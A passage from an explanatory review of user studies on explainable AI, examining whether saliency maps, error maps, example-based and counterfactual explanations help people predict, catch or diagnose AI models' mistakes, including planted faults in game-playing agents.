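On the test, the group with useful explanations did significantly better than the group with empty ones, but its lead over the group with no explanations was not significant. The group with empty explanations scored best in practice and worst on the test, so a study that stopped after the practice round would have made empty explanations look best.

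The three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the assistant, or in how well they thought the assistant explained things. Shymanski and colleagues had expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but their data did not support this. Their abstract still says that most explanations will raise satisfaction. They suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people because the screen blurred each time one appeared.

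People who had learned something gave much the same satisfaction ratings as people who had learned nothing, which is awkward for anyone who relies on such ratings. However, about 30 people per group answered the survey, so it could have missed a modest difference. The useful explanations also taught people chess rather than how the assistant worked.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on understanding when researchers measured it objectively.

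### Predicting what the model will do

The usual objective measure is forward simulation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits DARPA's program with formalising the idea behind it. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, people see a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predict what the model would do with an altered version of the case.

Both tests are easy to design badly. If people see an explanation of the same case they have to predict, it may reveal the model's output. LIME, for instance, shows the model's predicted probability alongside its list of feature weights. And if the model is usually right, people can score well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid both problems. In the forward test, they explained one set of cases and tested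 people on another. They also chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, so someone who always gave the right answer would predict the model's output only half the time.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Each student predicted a model's outputs first without explanations and then with explanations from one of five methods. These included LIME, a "prototype" method that shows a similar known case, and a composite of several explanations. Across 2,166 responses, accuracy without explanations averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the income records.

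Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The prototype method raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by about 10 points, also with a margin of 9. No method clearly helped with the film reviews, and the composite method did not clearly help with anything. Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons, so we would expect about one significant result by chance even if no method worked. They also acknowledge that the margins are wide enough to hide real benefits.

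In one of their failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its rating after several words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary" and "rich" to "vibrant". The model switched to negative. LIME had given tiny weights to five words and attributed nearly all of the positive score to a constant baseline, so students had no reason to expect from the explanation that the changes would matter. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 responses were correct, barely better than chance.

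Hase and Bansal also had the students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". The students rated the composite among the highest. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether a student would get the next answer right.

In another experiment, how well people could describe a model did not match how well they could predict it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple strategy game, built by researchers at Oregon State University, in which an agent repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack. The researchers recruited 124 people with no background in AI, most of them experienced gamers, and divided them into four groups. One group saw only the game. The second also saw saliency maps. The third saw the game with bars showing how much future reward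 the agent expected from each option, broken down into types such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The fourth saw the game with both the maps and the bars.

The reward bars were faithful in a strong sense, because they came directly from the values the agent added up to choose its target. They also seem to have helped people describe the agent, since participants who saw them wrote significantly better accounts of how it worked than those who did not. The group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with neither. Eight people noticed that the agent gave unreasonable weight to the risk of being penalised for damage to its own side, and all eight had seen the bars.

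Participants also predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, and those given explanations saw them only after making each prediction. No group improved over time, and the group that did best varied from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could not have helped much. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

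On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some people in the first group tried to consider everything they had seen, while those without explanations predicted correctly with a simple rule, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined (17 times against 10), a problem that an overseer with a queue of cases would share.

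An earlier experiment with a Pac-Man agent had a similar result. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reported that people predicted the agent's moves no better with maps that highlighted the important objects on the screen than with plain screenshots.

### How correct an explanation has to be

These experiments compared real explanation methods, which differ in many ways at once. If LIME beats another method, it may be more faithful or just easier to read. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated faithfulness by using an invented AI. The 200 participants each saw wiggly lines that the supposed AI sorted into two classes. Every line contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map highlighted the region that had determined the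 line's class, but did not show whether that region held a peak or a valley.

Because the researchers had built the rule, they could set exactly how correct the heat maps were. One group saw maps that fully covered the region that decided the AI's answer. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on that region. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

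| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | Compared with the level above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 62.5% | About 7 points lower, inconclusive |
| 70% | 54.4% | About 8 points lower, a significant drop |
| 55% | 52.5% | About 2 points lower, no meaningful difference |

Participants were also significantly less accurate with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct maps. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 10 points, or two more errors in 20, would matter. They could rule out a drop of that size between 70% and 55%, but not between 100% and 85%. The pattern suggests a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which an explanation is nearly worthless for this task. All the groups had explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the poorer maps were useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

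This makes the weakness of the randomisation test more serious. A map that is 70% correct depends heavily on the model, so it would presumably pass the test, yet people who used such maps here predicted only slightly better than chance. Developers with a real network usually don't know how correct their maps are, because they have no hidden peak to compare them with.

Even when the heat maps were fully correct, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many of the rest stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule when asked, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heat map without forming a correct mental model, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words.

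The participants' own reports did little to distinguish these groups. When the maps were only 55% correct, 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the maps were fully correct. Ratings of the explanations were related to participants' own prediction accuracy only in the fully correct condition, and only modestly. Users who can't otherwise tell how faithful an explanation is therefore can't judge it by whether they feel they understand the AI.

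### Predicting an answer without knowing whether it is right

A reader can predict an output without knowing whether it is right, as with the flu model and the patient with hay fever. Baer and colleagues' experiment could not show this because their imaginary AI was always right, so a map that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. They point out that a real model can learn a spurious pattern, and that an accurate explanation of such a model would be wrong about the task.

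The two tasks in Hase and Bansal's experiment illustrate the gap between predicting a model's output and knowing whether that output is correct. LIME helped students predict the model that guessed people's incomes, but a student who could foresee that the model would put someone above $50,000 had no way to know what that person really earned. With the film reviews, students could judge for themselves whether the model was right. It rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and most readers would question that rating even without an explanation.

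An overseer needs to know whether an output is right. She rarely needs to predict it, because the system displays it. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a reviewer has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, whether or not the AI got it right. If she rejects the AI's answer whenever she disagrees with it, she will catch 14 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 24 of the 80 right ones. Learning to predict the AI perfectly would change neither number unless it also taught her something about the questions or about where the AI goes wrong.

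Prediction is more useful to DARPA's operator of autonomous vehicles. If he can foresee that a vehicle will turn back in fog, he can keep it at home on foggy days, but he has to already know that turning back would be a mistake.

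## Recognising a single wrong answer

Several of the DARPA program's teams asked people to foresee an AI's mistakes, or had them make decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong, as well as testing whether they could predict its answers. The program funded SRI International's study and two studies of video by researchers in Florida and Dallas, according to their papers. Two other studies came from Texas A&M and Rutgers, which each led a program team.

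### Looking in the right place

SRI's team built a model that answers questions about images. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) showed paid workers an image and a question and asked them to predict whether the model would answer correctly. More accurate workers earned larger bonuses. Some workers saw only the image and the question, while others also saw an attention map, which highlights the parts of the image that the model weighted most heavily.

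Workers were right 57.18% of the time without a map and 56.87% with one, so the maps made no useful difference. Guessing would have given 50%.

To find out why, the researchers compared the maps with records of where people had looked when they answered the same questions. They divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid and defined a map's relevance as the rank correlation between the map and the human record. A relevance of 1 means that the two rank the 49 squares identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Workers were more likely to expect a right answer when relevance was high. But average relevance was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so workers were relying on a cue that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

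One example is a photograph of a dump truck with the question "What kind of truck is this?" The model answers "pickup". The attention map shows that the model attended to the right part of the image, the truck, so a worker would naturally expect a correct answer. But identifying the type of truck requires looking at the truck, whether the resulting answer is right or wrong. The map doesn't show what the model inferred from that part of the image.

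In the husky classifier, by contrast, the highlighted snow was plainly irrelevant. An attention map can expose a model that relies on the wrong part of an image, but many mistakes occur when the model is relying on the right part.

SRI's task also differed from ordinary oversight, because the workers had to judge the model without seeing its answer. An overseer who sees "pickup" next to a picture of a dump truck can reject the answer without a map if she knows what a dump truck looks like, and a map that highlights the truck won't help her if she doesn't.

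### A second network that predicts failure

Ray and colleagues then added a different kind of picture, which they called an error map. They made it in three steps:

1. They trained a second network to predict whether the first would answer wrongly. It received the image, the question, the first network's attention weights and its scores for the possible answers.
2. They applied GradCAM to the second network's prediction of failure, to find the parts of the image that pushed the prediction towards "wrong".
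3. They highlighted those parts and showed the result together with an attention map.

The error map highlights the truck as a warning to the user that the model may have trouble with it. Ray and colleagues expected users to read the two maps together and to doubt an answer when both highlighted the same region.

The final study had four groups. One saw no explanation, one saw the standard attention map, and the other two saw error maps combined with new attention maps. One of the new maps came from the single part of the model whose attention best separated right answers from wrong ones on other images. The other came from the second network, which the researchers had trained to imitate where people look. That map doesn't describe the first model's attention at all, and Ray and colleagues say they were aiming for helpfulness rather than faithfulness.

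Five workers judged each image and question in each group, for a total of 12,510 judgments. The paper reports accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers. If a prediction of failure counts as flagging the answer, those figures give a catch rate, a false rejection rate and d′.

| What workers saw | Judgments | Accuracy | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
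| No explanation | 3,300 | 57.18% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 0.34 |
| Standard attention map | 3,000 | 56.87% | 49.6% | 36.8% | 0.33 |
| Selected attention map and error map | 2,250 | 60.00% | 60.4% | 40.5% | 0.51 |
| Imitated human attention and error map | 3,960 | 60.13% | 55.1% | 34.8% | 0.52 |

The error maps seem to have helped. With the selected attention map, workers predicted 11 percentage points more of the model's failures, but they also wrongly doubted about 4 points more of its right answers. With the imitated human attention, they improved on both measures. The rise in d′ means they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But a d′ of about 0.5 is still poor, and overall accuracy rose by only 3 points. Ray and colleagues give no margins of error for these results. If all the judgments were independent, the margin on the 3-point gain would be between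 2 and 3 points, but five workers judged each image, so the actual margin is larger. The 11-point gain in predicted failures is harder to attribute to chance.

The paper claims a 30% improvement in users' accuracy but doesn't state what the 30% is a percentage of. Accuracy rose from 57.18% to 60.13%, so workers still misjudged the model about two times in five. The gain is 2.95 percentage points, or about 5% of the original accuracy. The margin over the 50% expected from guessing rose from 7.18 points to 10.13, an increase of 41%. The closest match to 30% is the gain as a share of that final margin (2.95 out of 10.13 points, or 29%), but that would be a strange way to calculate an improvement.

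It is also doubtful that explaining the model produced the gain. An error map is an image of the second network's prediction of failure. GradCAM passed the randomisation tests for saliency maps, but here it explains that prediction, not the first network's answer. The map could be perfectly faithful to the prediction and still show nothing about how the first network arrived at "pickup".

The second network's forecasts were about 70% accurate. If that held for the images in the user study, workers could have scored about 70% by following a plain label of "probably right" or "probably wrong". They scored 60% with the maps, so presenting the forecasts as maps may have made them much less useful.

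The researchers gave another reason to suspect that workers benefited mainly from the forecast. They had designed an automatic score for how helpful a map should be, which correlated strongly with workers' accuracy, and they tried to game it with fake attention maps. These highlighted the centre of the image when the second network predicted success and random places when it predicted failure. The fake maps contained no information about how the model worked, yet they scored 14.51, compared with 4.93 for the error maps. Workers never saw the fake maps, but would probably have learned to use them.

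No group in the study saw a confidence score, and no group saw error maps without attention maps. A fair test would have included a group that saw only a confidence score. Displaying one would have taken almost no extra work, because the model already calculated a probability for each of 3,129 possible answers. The study therefore supports warning people when an answer is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show that they also need an explanation.

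### Expecting the AI to agree

Without explanations, people tend to assume that an AI sees what they see. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) calls this belief projection. The Rutgers team asked 631 people on Mechanical Turk to guess which of two labels an image classifier would choose for each of 150 photographs. When the classifier was wrong, the choice was between the true label and the classifier's wrong one. Someone who recognised every object and expected the classifier to do the same would therefore predict all of its right answers and none of its mistakes.

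People who saw no explanations predicted 85.3% of the AI's right answers but only 32.5% of its mistakes. They were also worse at predicting mistakes with familiar objects than with unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if they were projecting their own knowledge onto the AI.

The full explanation combined saliency maps with examples, two photographs for each label. Yang and colleagues chose the examples by a method they call Bayesian teaching, which uses a second model as a stand-in for the human learner. In symbols,

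P(examples | label, image) ∝ *f*(label | image, examples)

where "label" is the classifier's answer and *f* is the probability that the stand-in, having seen the examples, would give the same answer. The method favours examples that would lead the learner to the classifier's label, whether or not that label is right.

With the full explanation, people predicted 44.0% of the mistakes, up 11 points, but only 78.9% of the right answers, down 6 points. Yang and colleagues consider this loss small relative to the gain in vigilance, and overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%.

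That rise depends on the mix of photographs. The researchers made the classifier wrong on 100 of the 150, which is useful for studying mistakes but far from normal use. If people recognised right and wrong answers at the same rates with a classifier that was wrong 10% of the time, the explanations would lower their accuracy from 80.0% to 75.4%. The explanations would raise accuracy only if the classifier was wrong more than about 36% of the time.

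The group averages correspond to a d′, a measure of how well people could tell where the classifier would make a mistake, of 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them. The explanations therefore mostly changed how readily people expected a mistake and did very little to help them tell where one would occur. The separate results for saliency maps fit this. The maps multiplied the odds that people would predict a mistake by about 1.5 when the classifier was wrong and about 1.8 when it was right. A reminder that the classifier often fails might have had a similar effect.

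Well-chosen examples, by contrast, helped people predict the classifier's right answers, especially for unfamiliar objects, but did not significantly help them predict its mistakes. This is a little worrying for oversight. Participants in the Rutgers task succeeded when they predicted the classifier's label, even if it was wrong. An overseer has to decide what is really in the photograph, so she should resist a wrong label, but examples chosen this way are meant to lead her to it.

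Saliency maps were most useful for exposing mistakes about familiar things. In one case, a classifier labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole", and the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building. Most people know enough about barns to find that odd, but they would also reject the label immediately without a map. An overseer needs more help when she can't tell two breeds of terrier apart, but then she will also find it harder to judge whether the map highlights the right features.

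### Explanations that point to the evidence

Explanations clearly improved people's decisions in a study of cooking videos. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) gave 160 people on Mechanical Turk 20 yes-or-no questions about what happened in the videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. The AI answered 16 correctly. Everyone could play the videos and learned the correct answer after giving their own.

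One group worked without AI, and another had AI support without explanations. The third group had AI support and also saw an explanation, which marked the video segments the AI had relied on and listed the actions, objects and places it had detected there. The fourth group saw explanations the AI had produced for other questions, so the marked segments were wrong for the question being asked.

People with accurate explanations made significantly fewer errors and were faster than people who saw only the AI's answers. Seeing only the AI's answers did not significantly improve on working alone. People with mismatched explanations were also faster than people who saw only the answers, but they made significantly more errors.

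Nourani and colleagues suggest that accurate explanations let people identify the AI's errors. They didn't report decisions on right and wrong answers separately, but people with accurate explanations agreed with the AI more often and made fewer errors than people with AI-only support. Together, these results imply that people with accurate explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers, but they don't show whether people caught more or fewer of its wrong ones.

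To see why, suppose that someone who gets AI support without explanations accepts 14 of the AI's 16 right answers and rejects 2 of its 4 wrong ones. She agrees with the AI 16 times and makes 4 errors. With explanations, she might accept all 16 right answers and reject 3 wrong ones, so that she agrees 17 times and makes 1 error. Or she might accept all 16 and reject only 1 wrong answer, so that she agrees 19 times and makes 3 errors. Agreement rises and errors fall in both cases, but in the second she catches only one of the AI's mistakes instead of two.

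People who saw the mismatched explanations agreed with the AI less and made more errors, so they must have rejected more of its right answers. Nourani and colleagues think these participants lost trust in the AI. The participants may also simply have jumped to the marked segment, seen no orange there and answered "no".

The accurate explanations probably helped because they shortened the search. Most of the videos were about two minutes long, and some ran to 15. Someone who knows which few seconds to watch can see for herself whether anyone cut an orange. She doesn't need to understand the AI, and there is no sign that people in the study had learned how it worked. When they later predicted the AI's answers to 20 new questions, those who had seen explanations did no better than those who had not. The program expected explanations to improve decisions by improving the user's mental model,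 but here they seem to have improved decisions without doing so.

### Trust in the system as a whole

An explanation can also change how much people trust an AI in general without helping them decide which of its answers to trust. This seems to have happened in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a study with 201 Mechanical Turk participants after exclusions. They went through a queue of news stories, half of them fake, and had to share 12 they thought were true. They could report or skip the others. They could also click to see the verdict and confidence of an AI assistant, which was right about three stories in four.

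Of the stories people shared without AI, 68.4% were true. With the assistant and all its explanations, 75.1% were true, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.050). The explanations brought no significant improvement over the assistant alone. Mohseni and colleagues did not separate the stories on which the assistant was right from those on which it was wrong.

One group saw only a heat map of the words that had influenced the assistant. These people had learned something about how it worked, since 63.5% of them mentioned keywords when they described its reasoning, compared with 17.9% of people with AI-only support. But they had a low opinion of the method, and estimated the assistant's accuracy at 46% on average. They agreed with it 51% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other groups.

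Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the heat maps helped people avoid overtrusting the assistant, a fake-news detector. But the assistant was right 75% of the time, and people with AI-only support already underestimated its accuracy, at 53%. The heat maps moved estimates further from the truth, although it is reasonable to distrust a detector that reacts to single words. Someone who agrees with only 51 of every 100 answers from such an assistant must reject at least 24 correct ones, even if she also rejects all 25 wrong ones.

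However, the agreement rate is hard to interpret because the researchers counted a decision as agreement only if the person had opened the assistant's verdict, so people who ignored the assistant also lowered the rate. The heat-map group opened fewer verdicts than the group with all the explanations. Some people in the heat-map group may have stopped consulting the assistant, which would avoid overreliance but also give up any help it could offer.

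The study also found that people who were better at predicting the assistant's verdicts shared more true stories (a correlation of 0.31). Mohseni and colleagues suggest that these people could guess when the assistant would fail. But anyone good at spotting fake news would also have predicted most verdicts of an assistant that was usually right, so the correlation would probably appear even if nobody could guess when the assistant would fail.

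In *How Level of Explanation Detail Affects Human Performance in Interpretable Intelligent Systems*, Rhema Linder, Mohseni and colleagues (2021) varied the amount of explanation in a fact-checking system. They found that more information improved people's understanding of the AI but took more time and attention to make sense of.

People's general opinion of a system also depends on what they see first. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had 110 students use a similar video system to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapples. Four of the rules involved things the system recognised reliably, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified. Some students started with the rules that showed the system's strengths, and others with those that showed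 its weaknesses. About half of each group had explanations.

Students who saw the system's weaknesses first made significantly fewer errors. They had apparently learned to check for themselves, although they also underestimated the system at tasks it did well. Explanations had no significant effect on errors in either order. Nourani and colleagues had hoped explanations would reduce the influence of first impressions, but found no evidence that they did.

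In a later test, the students predicted whether the system would match particular video frames to a search. The explanations made them significantly more confident in their predictions but not more accurate. Students with explanations were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those without. The difference in confidence was clearest among students who had seen the weaknesses first. Extra confidence without extra accuracy is bad for oversight, because overseers who doubt their own judgment have a reason to look again.

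Students with explanations also ran fewer searches for each rule. They may have worked more efficiently or checked less, and since their errors didn't change, the study doesn't show which. Videos that the system wrongly listed as matches were easier to find than those it wrongly left out, because they were usually in a short list that students could watch through. The videos it left out were usually in a much longer list, and the researchers expected that students missed many of them.

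## Finding a recurring fault in a model

The program's clearest successes came from tasks in which people looked for a recurring fault in a system. Someone who tests a system before use, or reviews it after a mission, can compare many cases and go back to the odd ones, whereas someone judging a single answer has only that case and usually little time. The reviewer needs to know whether the system fails in some regular way, not which individual answers are wrong. DARPA's operator of autonomous vehicles and the intelligence analyst who watches for drift both do this kind of work.

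Part of the reason is that weak hints add up over several cases. Workers using SRI's error maps had a d′ of about 0.5 for telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. If an explanation gives an equally weak hint about which of two agents has a fault, someone who sees one case from each agent will pick the faulty one about 64% of the time. If she sees ten independent cases from each and weighs them perfectly, her d′ rises to about 1.6 (0.5 × √10), and she will pick the faulty one about 87% of the time. But the hints add up only if the same fault causes them, so explanations of ten unrelated mistakes would help her no more than a single explanation would.

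Having many cases also creates work. Cabrera (2021) describes developers who sift through thousands of failures, many of them random one-offs, to find the systematic ones, and who then have to look for more evidence that a suspected pattern is real. The rarer the fault, the more cases they have to inspect. If a fault affects a share *p* of cases, someone who inspects *n* random cases has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects a third of cases, inspecting eight gives a 96% chance. If it affects 1%, a 95% chance of seeing it once takes about 300 cases, and the same chance of seeing it three times, probably the least anyone would want before calling it a pattern, takes about 630.

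### A StarCraft helper with planted faults

After its trouble with the Amidar agent, which had memorised its moves, Charles River's team built an AI for a custom StarCraft II game and chose the rules that its failures followed. On the map that Druce and colleagues describe, two groups of five marines defend a base against three enemies at a time. The player can control both groups or hand one to an AI helper. Each wave is worth up to 300 points, with 20 for each surviving marine and up to 100 for the condition of the base. Controlling both groups at once is hard, so a player has good reason to use the helper when it works.

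The helper failed in about a third of the waves. The team had trained it to recognise certain situations and respond by walking towards the enemy without attacking. Under one rule, it was to fail if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants had to work out such rules for themselves.

The explanations came from the team's own method, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning). It uses a second model that predicts the helper's actions from quantities a player would recognise, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. To explain an action, the software looks for changes in those quantities that would have led to a different action. One example in the software's documentation, XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, is that the AI would have moved to another location if there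 had been more than two enemies in the top half. The team trained the second model on several hundred episodes of play, and it was over 99% accurate on data not used in training. This is good evidence that the explanations were faithful in ordinary play, but weaker evidence about the altered situations they describe, as the team knew from Amidar.

The participants had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. They first did the whole task themselves, then played with the helper, and then played with it again after about an hour of guided practice with the explanations. An experimenter introduced each part of the display and had them read explanations aloud and say what each one meant, several times, before they could explore on their own. They also saw stark examples of the helper playing well and playing badly.

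After the session, participants had more accurate mental models and scored higher. They used the helper more when it was going to do well and less when it was going to fail. Some also worked around its faults. For example, a player who understood the rule about the bottom left quarter could position her own marines to draw enemies out of that quarter, and Druce and colleagues often saw this happen. *CAMEL*, Charles River Analytics' summary of the project, states that the evaluation supported all of its major hypotheses.

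It is hard to tell how large the benefit was, because Druce and colleagues give no sample size or effect sizes and leave the full findings to a separate write-up. Participants also saw the explanations last, when they had had the most practice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Druce and colleagues report no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, but that is weak evidence against a practice effect when the study's size is unstated. The study had no comparison group that spent the same hour watching replays of good and bad waves without explanations, so we can't separate what people learned from the explanations from what they learned by watching the helper closely.

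Practice doesn't easily account for the steering, though, because a player who had only got better at StarCraft would have no reason to lure enemies out of one particular corner. This is the most persuasive result in the study because every step in the argument for explanations had to hold: the explanation had to match the helper, and the player had to understand it, tell from it when the helper would fail, and act.

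The same method had done less well on a task that looked easier. Charles River Analytics reports that 22 people who used CAMEL explanations with a pedestrian classifier trusted and accepted the system more but were no better at predicting its behavior.

Even in StarCraft, some people in the pilot tests rejected correct explanations because no human would fail in that way. Others saw a few failures, called the AI "terrible" and were reluctant to use it at all, although it performed well in most waves. Many gave it human motives, saying that it was scared of the big enemies or got overwhelmed. The team used the read-aloud sessions and contrasting examples to address these problems. The AI stopped shooting when the number of marines was odd, which participants were right to find strange. But models do fail for reasons that no person would have, and an overseer who dismisses such explanations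 as absurd will miss those faults.

### A ship that the agent could not see

Anyone could see that the helper in the StarCraft game had failed, but Oregon State's team created a fault that people could not find by watching. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens and shelters behind barriers. They masked the ship in one agent's screen input, so that agent had no information about the ship's position. It still learned to score about as well as the normal agent, but needed 160 million training steps instead of 50 million.

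The researchers had tried other blind spots and found them too obvious or too harmless. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding. Removing the barriers from the agent's view made no difference, because it learned where they were.

Their explanations were altered pictures of the game. Given a screen on which the agent took some action, the method looks for the smallest change that would make it take a different action *a*′. In symbols, it looks for the *z*\* that minimises

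‖*z*\* − *z*‖², subject to the agent choosing *a*′ at *z*\*

where *z* is a compressed version of the agent's internal representation of the screen. The method finds *z*\* approximately, and another network then draws the corresponding picture. The software highlights whatever differs from the original. If an alien has vanished from the new picture, the alien presumably mattered to the agent's choice. The ship's position can't matter to an agent that doesn't see it, and in the flawed agent's altered pictures the ship never moved.

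Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent's sensors were malfunctioning and asked them which agent it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. The participants then went through ten sets of pictures for each agent and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a tally of their ticks and answered the two questions again.

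Another 30 people did the same with a simpler kind of explanation, a stored frame instead of a newly drawn picture. The software searched 25 million frames for one in which the agent's internal state was similar but its action was different.

| | Altered pictures (30 people) | Similar real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent, before explanations | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
| Picked the flawed agent, after explanations | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
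| Named the blind spot, before explanations | 0 | 0 |
| Named the blind spot, after explanations | 18 (60%) | 5 (17%) |

The rise from 57% to 90% is only ten more people but is unlikely to be luck. In the least favourable reading of the counts, 13 people switched to the right answer and three switched away from it, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Practice can't explain the rise either, because the second group had the same practice, tutorial and tally and didn't improve. In that respect, this is a better experiment than the StarCraft study.

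Olson and colleagues describe the second group's result inconsistently. In one passage, they write that both kinds of explanation significantly helped people identify the flawed agent, which contradicts their counts for the real frames. Elsewhere, they conclude that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one. That may be true, but the fall from 19 people to 14 was not statistically significant. The share who named the blind spot, 17%, was also barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

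The real frames confused people because they often differed from the original in too many ways at once. Aliens appeared or disappeared in large numbers, and in one example for the flawed agent the ship had moved, which hid what people needed to notice. A separate group of 30 people rated the generated pictures less realistic, at 4.00 out of 6 on average against 4.97 for the real frames. The generated pictures were still more useful because they differed from the original in only a few ways, so the changes stood out.

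The researchers generated the flawed agent's pictures with a different setting to make the changes more visible. This may have made the task easier, and it means the two agents' pictures may have differed for reasons other than the blind spot.

### Reviewing an agent in a structured way

How people use an explanation can matter as much as its content. Soldiers hold after-action reviews, in which they go through an exercise in a set order and discuss what they expected, what happened and why. Researchers at Oregon State adapted the practice into a procedure for assessing AI agents, called AAR/AI. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues argue in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* that someone deciding when to rely on an agent needs to locate its bugs, because an overall pass or fail doesn't tell her when not to rely on it.

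Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* reports that participants found some flaws in an AI's reasoning when they had only the explanation tools, and markedly more once the investigators told them to use the tools in a structured and rigorous way. Experiments that give people an explanation without instructions for using it may therefore underestimate what explanations can do. They may also be realistic, since many organisations will install such a tool without a procedure for using it.

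Most of this evidence concerns faults that researchers planted, but in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five experts looked for real flaws in a game-playing agent. The agent chose its moves by predicting how the game might continue, and the explanations showed those predictions as a branching tree. The experts started with games the agent had lost and found predictions that made no sense. In one case, the agent predicted that its bases would gain health over time, which the rules make impossible.

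The flaw was serious. The agent usually won, so late in its training it had rarely been in situations where its bases were close to destruction, and it needed more practice at them. However, the five experts knew what the tree should look like, because three were main developers of the system's software and the other two had designed the agent and its learning algorithms. An ordinary user might also have spotted an impossible prediction, since that requires only knowing the rules of the game, but would have had to know where to look in a very large tree.

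### What the successes had in common

In both main experiments, the researchers could state the fault in one sentence, and the explanations happened to describe the things it involved. CAMEL's explanations described the positions, health and numbers of units, and the hidden StarCraft rules combined those same features. Olson and colleagues' pictures showed changes to objects on the screen, and the fault involved one of those objects. These experiments show that people can recognise a fault that an explanation can express. If the StarCraft helper had failed whenever the player clicked quickly, no statement about marines and enemies would have revealed it.

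The participants in the Space Invaders study also knew that exactly one of two agents was flawed and that the flaw was one of four, which left eight possible answers. A tester at work doesn't know whether her system has a serious fault at all, and if she is too suspicious, she will hold back a good system. The experiment gives a rough measure of how often people catch a flaw, but it couldn't measure how often they would reject a sound system, because every participant saw a flawed agent.

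People found the faults largely by comparison. A ship that stays still in ten pictures means little until one has seen ten pictures from another agent in which it moves. The StarCraft participants likewise saw good waves contrasted with bad ones. A tester with a single model has no similar model without the fault to compare it with, though she may have an earlier version, or cases where the model does well.

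In the StarCraft study and the experts' study, people could also see the failure without any explanation, because the helper stopped shooting or the agent lost the game. They could then use the explanations to work out when or why the AI had failed. The Space Invaders study is the exception, but its fault was unusual because it didn't hurt the agent's score. Many of the faults that worry overseers fall between these cases, because they do harm, but only in situations the tester hasn't seen yet.

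Finally, the participants were taught what to do through tutorials, and in the StarCraft study an experimenter also sat with them as they went through the explanations. This condition is the easiest to reproduce outside the laboratory because it requires only time.

### Cues that nobody mentioned

Julius Adebayo, who had led the work on randomisation tests for saliency maps, later tested whether explanations reveal known bugs in image classifiers. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) covered several kinds of bug, including training images whose backgrounds predicted the label, training images with wrong labels, and networks with partly randomised weights. The explanations could reveal that a classifier relied on the background, but they did not conclusively identify the wrong labels. Some methods could not detect the randomised weights because their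 maps hardly depended on the network's upper layers.

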